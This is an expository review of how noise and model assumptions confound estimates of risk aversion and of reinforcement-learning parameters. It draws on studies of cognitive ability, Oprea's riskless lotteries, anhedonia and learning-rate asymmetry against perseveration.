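Estimates of risk aversion depend on where the model puts the random error. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 Danish adults and estimated the risk-aversion parameter γ at 0.66 with the error on utility and 0.75 with the error on γ itself. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The true values are unknown, but the gap between the two estimates is largest for these participants, as Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem would suggest.

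### Low ability: risk aversion or noise?

Between 2009 and 2013, economists reported that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more risk-averse, in studies of trainee truck drivers, Chilean high school graduates and a representative sample of Germans. Andersson, Holm and colleagues argue in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (2013, final version 2016) that the link may come from the lists of lottery choices these researchers used.

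Danish adults completed two lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, about a year apart. Each lottery paid one of two amounts with equal probability. On the first list, the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 crowns, and the riskier one paid 5 crowns or an amount that rose from 60 on the first row to 220 on the last. On the second list, the safer lottery paid 25 or 45, and the riskier one paid 5 or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery at row 3 of the first list and row 6 of the second.

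The measure of risk aversion is the number of safe choices. Someone who chooses at random on a fraction e of the rows will on average make

(1 − e) × (safe choices without errors) + 5e

safe choices, so errors pull the count towards five. A person with γ = 0.25, about the average that Andersson and colleagues estimated, makes three safe choices on the first list and six on the second when free of errors. With e = 0.4, the averages become 3.8 and 5.6. The same errors make this person look more risk-averse on one list and less on the other.

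A shift of one row changes the implied γ considerably. Four safe choices on the first list would imply a γ between about 0.31 and 0.44, and five on the second would imply a γ between 0 and about 0.16.

The participants came from a random sample of the population, although only about 11% of those invited completed the first experiment. They also had ten minutes to solve 20 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. Andersson and colleagues left out anyone who chose the same side on every row.

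| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Row where a risk-neutral person switches | 3 | 6 |
| People in the analysis | 1,756 | 1,142 |
| Correlation of test score with safe choices | −0.073 | +0.114 |
| Same correlation among the 905 people in both analyses | −0.120 | +0.084 |

Changing the payoffs, and with them the row where people should switch, was enough to reverse the apparent link between test scores and risk aversion. In the same group of people, those with higher scores seemed to like risk on the first list and dislike it on the second. Both correlations are small. A rise of one standard deviation in the test score went with about 0.14 fewer safe choices on the first list and between 0.14 and 0.2 more on the second.

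Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model with Wilcox's contextual error to both lists together. When they assumed that everyone was equally noisy, each extra puzzle solved lowered γ by 0.008, which was significant only at the 10% level. When they let noise vary with the test score and other characteristics, the effect on γ fell to 0.004, with a standard error of the same size. The effect on noise was much clearer. Solving ten more puzzles reduced the noise parameter, which averaged about 0.23, by 0.09.

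This is strong evidence that ability affects noise, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on risk aversion. A 95% confidence interval for the second estimate runs from about −0.012 to +0.004, which includes the first estimate of −0.008. Thomas Dohmen and his co-authors, who reported the German result, made the related point in 2018 that decision noise might be masking a real link between ability and risk aversion.

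In a follow-up, *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) again combined both lists with a model in which some people are noisier than others. They put the random error on the risk-aversion parameter, as Apesteguia and Ballester recommend, and added a tremble. Cognitive ability was still related to noise but not significantly to risk aversion. With the first list alone, modelling the noise was not enough to remove the bias, so the second list was needed. Some correlations between personality and risk aversion remained, which suggests that the method does not simply erase every correlation with risk aversion.

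The answer matters for policy. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If they avoid shares because they dislike risk, encouraging them to invest could make them worse off, but if they avoid them by mistake, clearer financial products might help.

### Risk aversion from imprecise perception

In the models so far, noise scatters choices around a person's indifference point but does not move it. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that noise shifts this point, to explain why people turn down favourable gambles over small sums. Winning or losing $10 barely changes a person's lifetime wealth, so it should barely change how much they value a further dollar.

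In their model, the person tries to earn as much money as possible on average, and utility has no curvature. But the person perceives amounts of money imprecisely, much as people perceive brightness or weight. Each reading is the logarithm of the amount plus a random error with standard deviation ν. Because a reading may be wrong, the person's best estimate lies between the reading and the amounts the person usually meets. This adjustment shrinks the difference between any two log readings to a fraction k of its size, and k is smaller when the readings are noisier.

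Suppose the choice is between a prize X with probability p and a sure amount C. The person takes the gamble if

k × (reading of log X − reading of log C) > log(1/p)

Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, sets out the choice probability that follows. With k for the shrinkage, it is

P(gamble) = Φ( (log(X/C) − (1/k) log(1/p)) / (√2 ν) )

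where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With perfect perception k is 1, and the person takes an even chance of a prize if the prize is more than twice the sure amount. With k = 0.6, the prize has to be about 3.2 times the sure amount. An even chance of $10 is then worth about $3.15 to the person, almost the same as for the person with a = 0.165 and no perceptual error.

The observer can tell these two people apart by raising the stakes. An even chance of $100 is worth $31.50 to the person with imprecise perception, but only $4.20 to the person with a = 0.165. The power function x^(1−γ) is harder to rule out. Someone with that utility function is indifferent when

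log(X/C) = (1/(1 − γ)) log(1/p)

which is the same condition with 1 − γ in place of k. If this person also makes random errors of the right size in judging the log of the sure amount that the gamble is worth, the two models give every choice of this kind the same probability. A person with γ = 0.4 and a person with k = 0.6 are then observationally equivalent, although the first dislikes risk and the second only misperceives numbers.

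Separating the two models requires data other than these choices. Khaw and colleagues' model ties k to ν, so anything that makes a person perceive amounts less precisely should make their choices both more erratic and more risk averse. The utility model does not predict a change in γ. A researcher could therefore measure how precisely people perceive magnitudes in a separate task and check whether this predicts their risk aversion, which is the approach described in Garcia's title.

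The Danish results count against explanations of this type, because the noisier participants took more risks on the second list. Andersson and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal that less able people avoid risk because they evaluate utility noisily. The objection is not decisive, because a person could both misperceive amounts and make careless mistakes, and the mistakes alone could produce the reversal.

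### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether people would behave as if they disliked or liked risk when there was none. Klement's *Casting doubt on risk preferences* describes the set-up for general readers. The 673 volunteers saw each lottery as 100 boxes containing amounts of money, one of which would be opened at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes, so a 10% chance of $25 became 10% of $25, or $2.50 for certain.

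Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people overvalue small chances of a gain in a lottery and undervalue large ones, and do the opposite with losses. For example, according to the research blog Data Colada, people will pay more than $1 for a 1% chance of $100, and more than $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirrors, often just as strongly. The people who showed it most in the mirrors also tended to show it most in the lotteries.

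A mirror has a correct value, so risk preference cannot explain why someone who understands it values it wrongly. Oprea attributes these errors to complexity, meaning the difficulty of combining many pieces into one value. If the same errors affect lottery choices, an economist who fits a utility function to those choices will mistake some of the effects of complexity for risk preference.

Banki and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and reached a different conclusion. They report that 75% of the participants made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies did. In a revised abstract, they report that the participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory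 predicts.

Random answers could produce the pattern, just as they distorted the Danish lists. Suppose answers must lie between $0 and $25, and a person gives the correct value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Their average valuation will be $4.50 instead of $2.50 for 10% of $25, and $20.50 instead of $22.50 for 90% of $25. The person seems to overvalue small shares and undervalue large ones. Someone who answers at random in both tasks will show the pattern in both, which would explain the correlation between them.

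Oprea replied that some of these criticisms refute claims he had not made and did not need for his argument that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he adds that he does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour, but questions what it describes. His 2022 draft, *Simplicity Equivalents*, suggested that complexity, rather than risk or risk preferences, may drive much of the behaviour.

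Participants who passed the comprehension questions valued mirrors correctly but still showed the pattern for lotteries, which is evidence against the stronger claim that complexity explains all of it. Their results are weaker evidence about everyone else, because people who understand an unfamiliar task at once are also likely to find the arithmetic easy. Excluding the rest therefore removes many of the people for whom complexity would matter most. A clearer test would first teach everyone the difference between a lottery and a mirror, then make the mirrors harder to add up without changing their value. If complexity is responsible, valuations should become less accurate even among people who know there is no risk.

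## Reward-learning tasks: slow learning, weak reward or noisy choice

When people aren't told the odds, they have to learn them, so the observer has to estimate a learning rule as well as a utility function and a decision rule. Psychologists usually study this with tasks like the two buttons, where each option gives a reward with a probability the participant doesn't know. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, describe a typical experiment that Samuel Gershman ran with 166 people. Each person made about 100 choices, in blocks of 25. Each choice gave a reward of 1 or 0, and people saw only the outcome of the option they had chosen.

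To fit α and β to one person's choices, a researcher tries many pairs of α and β. For each pair, a program runs through the person's choices and rewards, updates the option values after each reward, and computes the probability that the softmax rule gives to the option chosen next. The product of these probabilities is the pair's likelihood, and the pair with the highest likelihood is the maximum likelihood estimate.

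### The ridge

Suppose a person presses B, A, A, A, A, B, A, A, A, A and wins on the second, third, fifth, seventh and eighth presses. The table shows the best-fitting β at each of four learning rates, assuming both values start at zero and ρ = 1.

| Learning rate α | Best-fitting β | Probability of these ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.99% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.98% |
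| 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.66% |

The first three rows fit almost equally well, although α varies fivefold. Some other combinations of α and β fit worse. With α = 0.5 and β = 7.2, for example, the probability of the choices falls to 0.15%. In a plot of the likelihood against α and β, the combinations that fit well form a ridge that is steep on both sides and nearly flat along the top.

The reason is visible if one writes out the value of A in terms of its past outcomes. If r₁ is the outcome of the latest press of A, r₂ the one before, and so on, then A adds

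αβ × (r₁ + (1 − α)r₂ + (1 − α)²r₃ + …)

to the log-odds of choosing A. So αβ is the effect of the latest outcome, and 1 − α is the share of that effect that survives each further press. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, wins on the last five presses add 1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. With α = 0.25 and β = 4.2, they add 1.05, 0.79, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.33. No single outcome differs in its effect by more than 0.08, which changes a choice probability by at most two percentage points.

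Longer blocks help because they show how long old outcomes keep affecting choices. But in a long block with fixed reward chances, the person's preference settles, and further choices mostly measure β. Reversing the reward chances makes the person learn again. The slow and fast learners from the two-button example were hard to tell apart after one or two wins, but they differed by 37 percentage points after three presses in which A no longer gave rewards.

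The ridge also depends on β. If β is 0.5, even someone who is sure that A gives a reward and B doesn't will choose A only 62% of the time, so the learning rate hardly affects the choices. At β = 0, the learning rate can't be identified. At the other extreme, someone who values A at 0.2 more than B chooses it 99.8% of the time if β is 30 and 99.995% if β is 50. Seeing even one mistake would take many hundreds of such choices.

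### Parameter recovery

Spektor and Kellen simulated 100,000 participants with true learning rates up to 1 and true sensitivities up to 50. They estimated both parameters from the simulated choices. In the table, r² is the share of variation that the true and estimated values have in common, and the interval is the average width of a participant's 95% interval, as a share of the parameter's possible range.

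| Design | r² for α | Interval for α | r² for β | Interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, four blocks of 25 | 0.83 | 42% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Four blocks of 50 | 0.91 | 30% | 0.62 | 58% |
| Four options | 0.88 | 34% | 0.61 | 60% |
| Outcomes of both options shown | 0.90 | 30% | 0.64 | 58% |

With the standard design, a researcher can tell very slow learners from very fast ones but can say little about an individual's β. Showing people the reward the other option would have given helps about as much as doubling the number of choices. Even with 2,000 choices, the interval for β covered a third of β's range on average, partly because nearly all choices look the same at the high end of that range.

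Poor recovery can lead to contradictory descriptions of the same person. Spektor and Kellen cite a 2015 analysis by Humphries and colleagues, who used a more complex learning model to analyse a gambling task. In one set of estimates, a participant had a good memory and chose consistently. In an equally good set, the same participant had a poor memory, chose inconsistently and cared more about losses than wins.

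Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, had much better results. They simulated single blocks of 60 choices with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and values of β from 1 to 36, and recovered all the parameters well unless β was very low. Their task gave people more to learn from on each trial, because each option brought a win and a loss of up to £1 and people saw the amounts for both options. The results are compatible with Spektor and Kellen's, since the design is more informative and the range of β is narrower. Recovering α and β in one task therefore doesn't show that they can be recovered in another.

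A parameter can be recovered well and still have more than one interpretation. Pulcu and Browning's 70 real participants had a lower estimated β in blocks where the wins or losses were noisier. By van Maanen and Miletić's argument, people may have either chosen more erratically in those blocks or valued each pound less. A recovery study that fixes ρ at 1 in both the simulation and the estimation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

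Recovery studies also usually assume that the model is true. *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* (2013) reports simulations of learners who raise their learning rate after surprising outcomes. Fitting a model with a fixed learning rate to their choices gave estimates of α that were too high and of β that were too low. The learners looked more erratic than they were, because the model treated their sensible adjustments as noise. The same could happen with real data, since Pulcu and Browning found that people learn faster in blocks where the average amounts keep changing. Reversals help to separate α from β, but they may therefore also make a fixed α a worse description of learning.

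Starting values can cause a similar problem. Spektor and Kellen found that recovery got much worse when they simulated people who began with values of 0.5 and fitted a model that began at 0, or the other way round.

### Borrowing information from other people

One remedy is to use a prior, which favours parameter values that are common in the population. In 2016, Gershman proposed estimating the prior from a separate group of people who had done the same kind of task. He reported that this made the parameter estimates more reliable and improved predictions of people's choices.

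Spektor and Kellen tested whether Gershman's method also brings the estimates closer to the true values. When they fitted the learning model to Gershman's participants, many estimates were at or near their limits, with learning rates near 0 or 1 and some values of β at the maximum of 50. A flat likelihood would be expected to produce such extremes, so a prior based on these estimates may mostly reflect estimation error. Gershman's method also uses a separate prior for each parameter, so it can make extreme values less likely but has no information about which values of α and β tend to occur together.

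In the most favourable case, where Spektor and Kellen drew simulated people from exactly the population that the prior described, the prior raised r² from about 0.3 to 0.4 for both parameters of the simplest model, and the estimates were still poor. When the simulated people came from a different population, the same prior made recovery slightly worse. Results were mixed in more complex models. Spektor and Kellen also tried a fully Bayesian version on choices between lotteries. Unlike the earlier prior, it used the relationship between parameters, but it did not reliably help.

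A prior can improve predictions by pulling unusual estimates towards the average, which limits the effect of a few odd choices. But parameter recovery can still be poor, because every point on the ridge predicts nearly the same choices.

The same caution applies to reliability, the agreement between a person's estimates from one session to the next. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022) reports that in a task with reversals, estimates that borrowed information from the group were far more reliable than estimates from each person's choices alone. This helps researchers rank people consistently. But the estimates will agree and still be wrong if the model attributes the effects of weak reward to noisy choice in both sessions.

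### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options that seem about equally good. The response time on each trial therefore gives information about how much the options differ in value, while the choice shows only which one the person picked.

Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, first measured how much relying on choices alone increases the sample size a study needs. To detect a correlation of 0.3 between learning rate and another trait with 80% power, a researcher needs about 136 participants, 60% more than the 85 a standard calculation suggests. Estimating the parameters from choices and response times together substantially improved recovery of learning rates in both simulated and real data. Adding priors helped further in the simulations, but in the real data, where the priors may have been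 wrong, they interfered with the benefit of the response times.

*Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) finds that patients with schizophrenia had a lower learning rate than other participants. Earlier studies that modelled only choices had missed this, including one that used the same data. The 2026 model, which also includes response times, accurately predicted how people performed in a later test phase that was not used to fit it, while the choice-only model predicted better performance than people achieved. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the model's extra parameters could not adapt to the test data.

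Response times can also divide β into two parts. In one common model, noisy evidence for A or B builds up until it reaches a threshold θ on one side or the other. If the average speed is m times the value difference, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2θm(Q_A − Q_B)))

This is the softmax rule with β = 2θm. A cautious person has a high θ and is slow but consistent, while a person with a high m is fast and consistent, so response times help to separate the two. Response times still can't separate m from reward strength, ρ, because doubling ρ and halving m doesn't change the probability of any choice or response time.

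Models of response time also need their own normalisation. Van Maanen and Miletić reanalysed one of their experiments, which related simple decisions to people's ability to reproduce a time interval. When they fixed the noise, people with worse timing appeared to need less evidence before deciding. When they fixed the threshold, the same people appeared to accumulate evidence for the wrong answer faster. As in their faint-signal simulation, the two descriptions do not contradict each other.

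### Does anhedonia weaken reward or slow learning?

These distinctions matter in research on depression. If people with anhedonia get less from each reward, treatment might aim at enjoyment, but if they learn too slowly from rewards, the problem might lie in the dopamine signals thought to drive learning. Huys and colleagues combined six experiments with 313 participants to try to separate the two explanations.

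All six experiments used the task with cartoon faces. In the usual version, the short mouth measured 11.5 millimetres and the long one 13, and the mouth appeared for a tenth of a second. There were three blocks of 100 trials. Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, and wrong answers never did.

The largest experiment compared 85 healthy people with and without a history of depression, and the second largest tested 80 volunteers with and without the threat of an electric shock. Others compared 23 people with current depression to 25 controls, and students and other healthy volunteers (57 in total) with high or low depression scores. Other participants were 19 people with bipolar disorder and 24 healthy volunteers who took either a placebo or a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors.

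Anhedonia was linked to lower reward strength in the 255 people with complete questionnaires, and the link remained significant after correction for eight comparisons (p = 0.005). Since estimates of reward strength and learning rate were correlated, Huys and colleagues also removed the part of reward strength that learning rate could predict, and the link remained. They then simulated all the experiments 70 times from the fitted model. Reward strength was again related to anhedonia, with a median p-value of 0.04, compared with 0.71 for learning rate. The correlation between the two estimates therefore probably did not create the result.

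The comparisons between groups gave weaker evidence. For people with and without current depression, a model with a difference in reward strength explained the data more than 20 times better than one with a difference in learning rate, but neither did more than three times better than a model with no group difference. If the groups differ, the difference is more likely to be in reward strength, but these comparisons give little reason to think that they differ at all. Pramipexole, by contrast, seemed to lower the learning rate rather than change reward strength. That would fit the idea that a low dose reduces dopamine signals, though the result comes from only 24 people.

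### Could it be noisier choice?

The choices in this task cannot distinguish low reward strength from low choice sensitivity, for the reason given in the two-button example. But some kinds of noise are more plausible than others. In Huys and colleagues' model, the log-odds of an answer depend on the learned rewards and also on an instruction weight, which measures how strongly the person tends to report the mouth correctly. With β included, the log-odds would be

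β × (difference in instruction weight + difference in learned value)

If anhedonia made people generally careless, it would lower β, so anhedonic participants would judge the mouths less accurately and also care less about which answer paid better. Carelessness could still be the explanation if they also followed the instructions more strongly, by just enough to offset the loss of accuracy. No choice data could rule this out, but it would be a strange coincidence.

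People with anhedonia might judge the mouths as steadily as anyone else but use what they have learned about rewards less consistently. This would look exactly like low reward strength. Comparing anhedonia with the instruction weight would test for general carelessness but would not detect this narrower kind of noise, which is therefore harder to rule out.

Even if noise played no part, ρ would measure how much past rewards influence choice, not pleasure directly. Huys and colleagues regard this influence as closer to wanting than to liking. They mention several studies that found no relationship between scores on anhedonia questionnaires and how pleasant people found a sugar solution.

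### Later evidence

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, combined 27 articles with 3,085 participants, of whom 1,242 had a mood or anxiety disorder. They first averaged the published estimates in the usual way. Patients' β was 0.215 standard deviations lower than controls', and no learning rate differed significantly. These results fit either weaker reward or noisier choice. Pike and Robinson note that β mixes noise, exploration and sensitivity to outcomes.

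The articles used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them. Pike and Robinson therefore used each participant's published estimates to simulate that person's choices in five standard tasks, then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. The difference in β almost disappeared, at 0.003 standard deviations. Patients learned faster from punishments, by 0.107 standard deviations, and slightly more slowly from rewards, by 0.021. Pike and Robinson tentatively suggest that therapists should help people to pause before changing their behaviour after a bad outcome, rather than try to make the outcome feel less unpleasant.

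The reported 95% interval for the difference in punishment learning, 0.107 to 0.108, is far too narrow because it reflects millions of simulated choices rather than the number of participants. With 1,242 patients and 1,843 controls, sampling error alone would give an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.18. By the same calculation, the difference in reward learning is indistinguishable from zero.

The simulations also start from the published estimates, so any errors along the ridge carry over. Pike and Robinson found that their method recovered differences in sensitivity poorly, and that the difference in β was larger when they accounted for study quality. The disappearance of the β effect is therefore weak evidence that patients value rewards normally. The results also cover mood and anxiety disorders in general, and many patients may have had little anhedonia.

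The ridge may help to explain why *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* reports nearly the reverse of Huys and colleagues' result. The paper links anhedonia to a lower learning rate (α) and a higher sensitivity. That combination is a move along the ridge, so some of the apparent rise in sensitivity could be compensation for an underestimated α, or the other way round. The associations also disappeared when the researchers included participants without depression. The result may still be right, but the two associations should not count as independent findings.

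The type of task seems to matter too. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026) finds that people with anhedonic traits have intact basic reward learning when they choose among three options whose reward chances change. It contrasts this with an earlier meta-analysis of depression by Halahakoon and colleagues, which found a difference of 0.64 standard deviations in tasks that measure bias towards a better-paid answer, but only 0.35 in reinforcement learning tasks. The cartoon-face task measures that bias. If anhedonia reduced reward strength everywhere, it should also make people choose less consistently in the three-option task. It may mainly affect how much rewards sway people's judgements when they are unsure.

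People with anhedonia may instead differ in how much they expect reward chances to change. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* (2026) fits a model in which people also learn how quickly those chances change. People with more anhedonia initially expected less change and revised this expectation faster. Both effects were small, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the variation. But someone who expects stable reward chances has good reason to give each new outcome little weight, and their learning rate will change as they revise that expectation. In a model with a fixed α, this behaviour would have to appear as slow learning, noisy choice or weak reward.

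## Learning more from good news, or repeating past choices

The learning model in the previous section uses one learning rate for every outcome. Many psychologists think that people in fact update more when their own choice turns out better than expected than when it turns out worse. To test this, they give the model two learning rates:

Q ← Q + α⁺(r − Q) if r is higher than Q

Q ← Q + α⁻(r − Q) if r is lower than Q

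Someone whose α⁺ is larger than their α⁻ will come to overrate the options they choose. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that this asymmetry generally appears across tasks and species, and that it makes people too optimistic about future rewards. But people who learn equally from good and bad outcomes could make much the same choices if they tend to repeat past choices, in which case the bias would be in the decision rule rather than the learning rule.

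### The evidence for a learning bias

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, asked people to choose between pairs of symbols. Each symbol paid €0.50 with a fixed chance of 25% or 75%. Each person made 96 choices across four pairs.

| Possible outcomes | People | α⁺ | α⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €0.50 or nothing | 50 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
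| Win or lose €0.50 | 35 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The average for the first experiment combines two groups of 25 people. For one group, a single learning rate explained the choices better once the comparison allowed for the extra parameter. The other group had an average α⁺ of 0.27 and an α⁻ of 0.04, so they hardly learned from disappointments. When both symbols in a pair paid only 25% of the time, this second group settled on one symbol more firmly than the first group did. This pattern fits a learning bias, but a habit of repeating choices would also produce it.

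Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people learn more from good news in general or only from news that supports their choice. One group of 20 saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and another 20 also saw what the other symbol would have paid. The second group learned more from wins than from losses on the chosen symbol, but more from losses than from wins on the one they did not choose. Palminteri and colleagues call this a confirmation bias. In both groups, people with a larger bias did worse after the better symbol in a pair became the worse one.

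### Two ways to produce a streak

The rival model adds a record of past choices, C, for each option. When the person chooses A, its record moves towards 1 and B's moves towards 0:

C_A ← C_A + τ(1 − C_A)

C_B ← C_B + τ(0 − C_B)

The log-odds of choosing A are then

β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B)

Here φ is the strength of the tendency to repeat, and τ determines how quickly old choices stop mattering. If τ is 1, only the latest choice counts.

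Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, everything starts at zero, and three people with β = 2 press A four times. The first learns equally from wins and losses, with α = 0.3. The second is an optimist, with α⁺ = 0.5 and α⁻ = 0.2. The third learns like the first but also tends to repeat past choices, with φ = 1 and τ = 0.4. The table shows how likely each is to choose A again.

| Outcome of the latest press | Even learner | Optimist | Even learner who repeats |
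|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 65% | 73% | 73% |
| Loss | 46% | 60% | 61% |
| Win | 62% | 77% | 78% |
| Loss | 43% | 64% | 65% |

After two wins and two losses, the plain even learner leans towards B, while the other two still favour A. The optimist sticks with A because the losses took little off A's value, leaving it at 0.28. The repeater values A at −0.13, below the untried B, but its four presses of A have added 0.87 to the log-odds of pressing it again. In both cases, pressing A helps sustain the streak, because each press gives the optimist another chance of a win, which it overweights, and strengthens the repeater's tendency to press A again.

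The tendency to repeat choices could also come from what the person likes, rather than from the decision rule. If choosing an option made the person like it more, and this liking added (φ/β)C to its learned value, every choice would have the same probability as before. An observer therefore couldn't tell from these choices whether the person has a habit of pressing A or has grown fond of A by pressing it. Some psychologists have proposed that choosing an option does make people like it more.

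### How each bias passes for the other

Kentaro Katahira showed in 2018 that fitting two learning rates to people who learn evenly but repeat their choices produces a false asymmetry. The first press in the example shows how. A win raises the repeater's log-odds of choosing A by 0.6 through learning and by 0.4 through repetition, 1.0 in all. A loss lowers them by 0.6 through learning and raises them by 0.4 through repetition, a net fall of only 0.2. An observer who knows that β is 2 but leaves out repetition has to attribute both changes to learning, and so infers

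α⁺ = α + φτ/β = 0.5

α⁻ = α − φτ/β = 0.1

although the true learning rate is 0.3 in both cases.

An observer can also make the reverse error and mistake optimistic learning for a tendency to repeat choices. A win raises the optimist's log-odds by 1.0 and a loss lowers them by 0.4. An observer who assumes equal learning from wins and losses will explain this with a learning rate of 0.35 and a tendency to repeat that adds 0.3 after every press. Simulations in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (Sugawara and Katahira, 2021) confirmed this error. Optimistic learners appeared to repeat their choices, and pessimistic learners, with α⁻ above α⁺, appeared to avoid them.

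After one press, the two accounts are indistinguishable. A second press begins to separate them, because the new outcome partly overwrites the old one, and for the optimist a win overwrites more than a loss does. Winning rather than losing on the first press adds 0.70 to the optimist's log-odds if the second press wins and 1.12 if it loses. For the repeater, it adds 0.84 in both cases. Katahira therefore proposed testing whether the effect of an earlier outcome depends on the outcome that followed it.

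This test is less reliable than the calculation suggests, because the calculation holds everything before the two presses fixed. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, simulated an ordinary task in which one option paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. Simulated learners who learned equally from good and bad news showed the supposed sign of optimism, whether they tended to repeat or avoid their past choices. The test did better in the task with reversals that Katahira designed it for, but it still misclassified people who avoid recent choices as optimists.

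### Fitting both together

A more direct approach is to fit a model that includes two learning rates and a tendency to repeat past choices. Sugawara and Katahira did this with data from 143 people who performed Palminteri and colleagues' task online. With two learning rates alone, the earlier asymmetries reappeared. They vanished when the model also included a gradually fading record of past choices, whether people saw one outcome or two.

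The length of the record of past choices mattered, because a significant asymmetry remained when the model included only the latest choice. Palminteri and colleagues considered repetition in 2017 and found that confirmation bias explained the choices better, but their repetition model also included only the latest choice. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed those data with a longer record, the bias disappeared in the group that saw one outcome and shrank in the group that saw both.

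They also reanalysed data from 16 people in an experiment with options that differed in risk, published by Yael Niv and colleagues in 2012. Those people had learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and this opposite asymmetry remained after allowing for repetition, of which there was almost no sign. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers have not agreed on the direction of the asymmetry. Its title suggests that starting values, which also affected recovery in Spektor and Kellen's simulations, may be part of the reason. If a person expects 0.5 at first but the model starts at 0, an initial outcome of 0 disappoints the person but leaves the model's estimate unchanged, whatever α⁻ is.

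The group that first reported the asymmetry responded with a larger reanalysis. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022) covers nine experiments, including Sugawara and Katahira's, with 363 people and 126,192 choices in total. Adding gradual repetition to the model significantly reduced the confirmation bias, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and in all of them combined. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri accordingly treat both processes as detectable in people in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2025).

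### Why the joint model can still mislead

A model that includes both processes can still attribute the effects of one to the other. Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted a model with repetition but no confirmation bias to each person's choices in ten experiments, then used it to simulate choices 1,001 times per person. When they fitted the joint model to the simulated choices, they found a confirmation bias in nearly all the experiments.

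Part of the cause was a prior, used in most of the earlier studies, that pulls φ towards zero. In recovery tests with this prior, estimates of φ were 0.29 too low on average and the gap between the learning rates was 0.031 too large, because the fit attributed some repetition to the learning rates instead of φ. Removing the prior reduced the false bias but did not eliminate it. In one typical design, the bias disappeared only with about 7,000 choices per person, while experiments usually collect 200 to 400.

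The two processes are only weakly identified in this design. Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimated bias was larger than it would be for learners who learn equally from good and bad news but have the same tendency to repeat choices, rather than whether it was above zero. The table shows where each method found a significant gap between the two learning rates.

| Experiment | People | Joint model, usual method | Corrected test |
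|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre and colleagues, win or nothing | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, win or lose | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Palminteri and colleagues, one outcome shown | 20 | No | No |
| Palminteri and colleagues, both shown | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Chambon and colleagues, four experiments | 20 to 30 each | In two | In the same two |
| Sugawara and Katahira, one outcome shown | 143 | No | No |
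| Sugawara and Katahira, both shown | 143 | Yes | No |

By this measure, the correction overturns only one result. But when researchers divide the gap by the sum of the two learning rates, as many do, the correction reduces the number of significant experiments from eight to four. The combined data show a significant bias by either measure. The gap is around 0.1, compared with 0.14 and 0.27 in Lefebvre and colleagues' original estimates.

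The evidence therefore favours a real but smaller asymmetry alongside a tendency to repeat past choices. Oddly, the largest sample shows no asymmetry. Sugawara and Katahira gave people 1.5 seconds to respond, while Palminteri and colleagues set no time limit, so time pressure may have made people rely more on habit. No experiment in the table tested this by varying the time limit.

The joint model is less trustworthy for assessing a single person or comparing groups. Some researchers report that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learn less from bad outcomes. Vidal-Perez and colleagues point out that if these patients simply repeat choices more, some of that repetition would appear in the joint model as a learning deficit. The corrected test doesn't solve this problem, because it gives a result for the group as a whole, not an unbiased estimate for each person.

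### Tasks that separate the accounts

Changing who makes the choice does not clearly separate the two explanations. In the experiments by Chambon and colleagues, people chose freely on some trials and had no say on others. *linkpost choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes their abstract, which reports that the bias appeared only after free choices. That result counts against a general preference for good news, but not clearly against repetition. If people build up a habit only from choices they make themselves, a model that leaves out repetition would show a false bias after free choices and none after forced ones.

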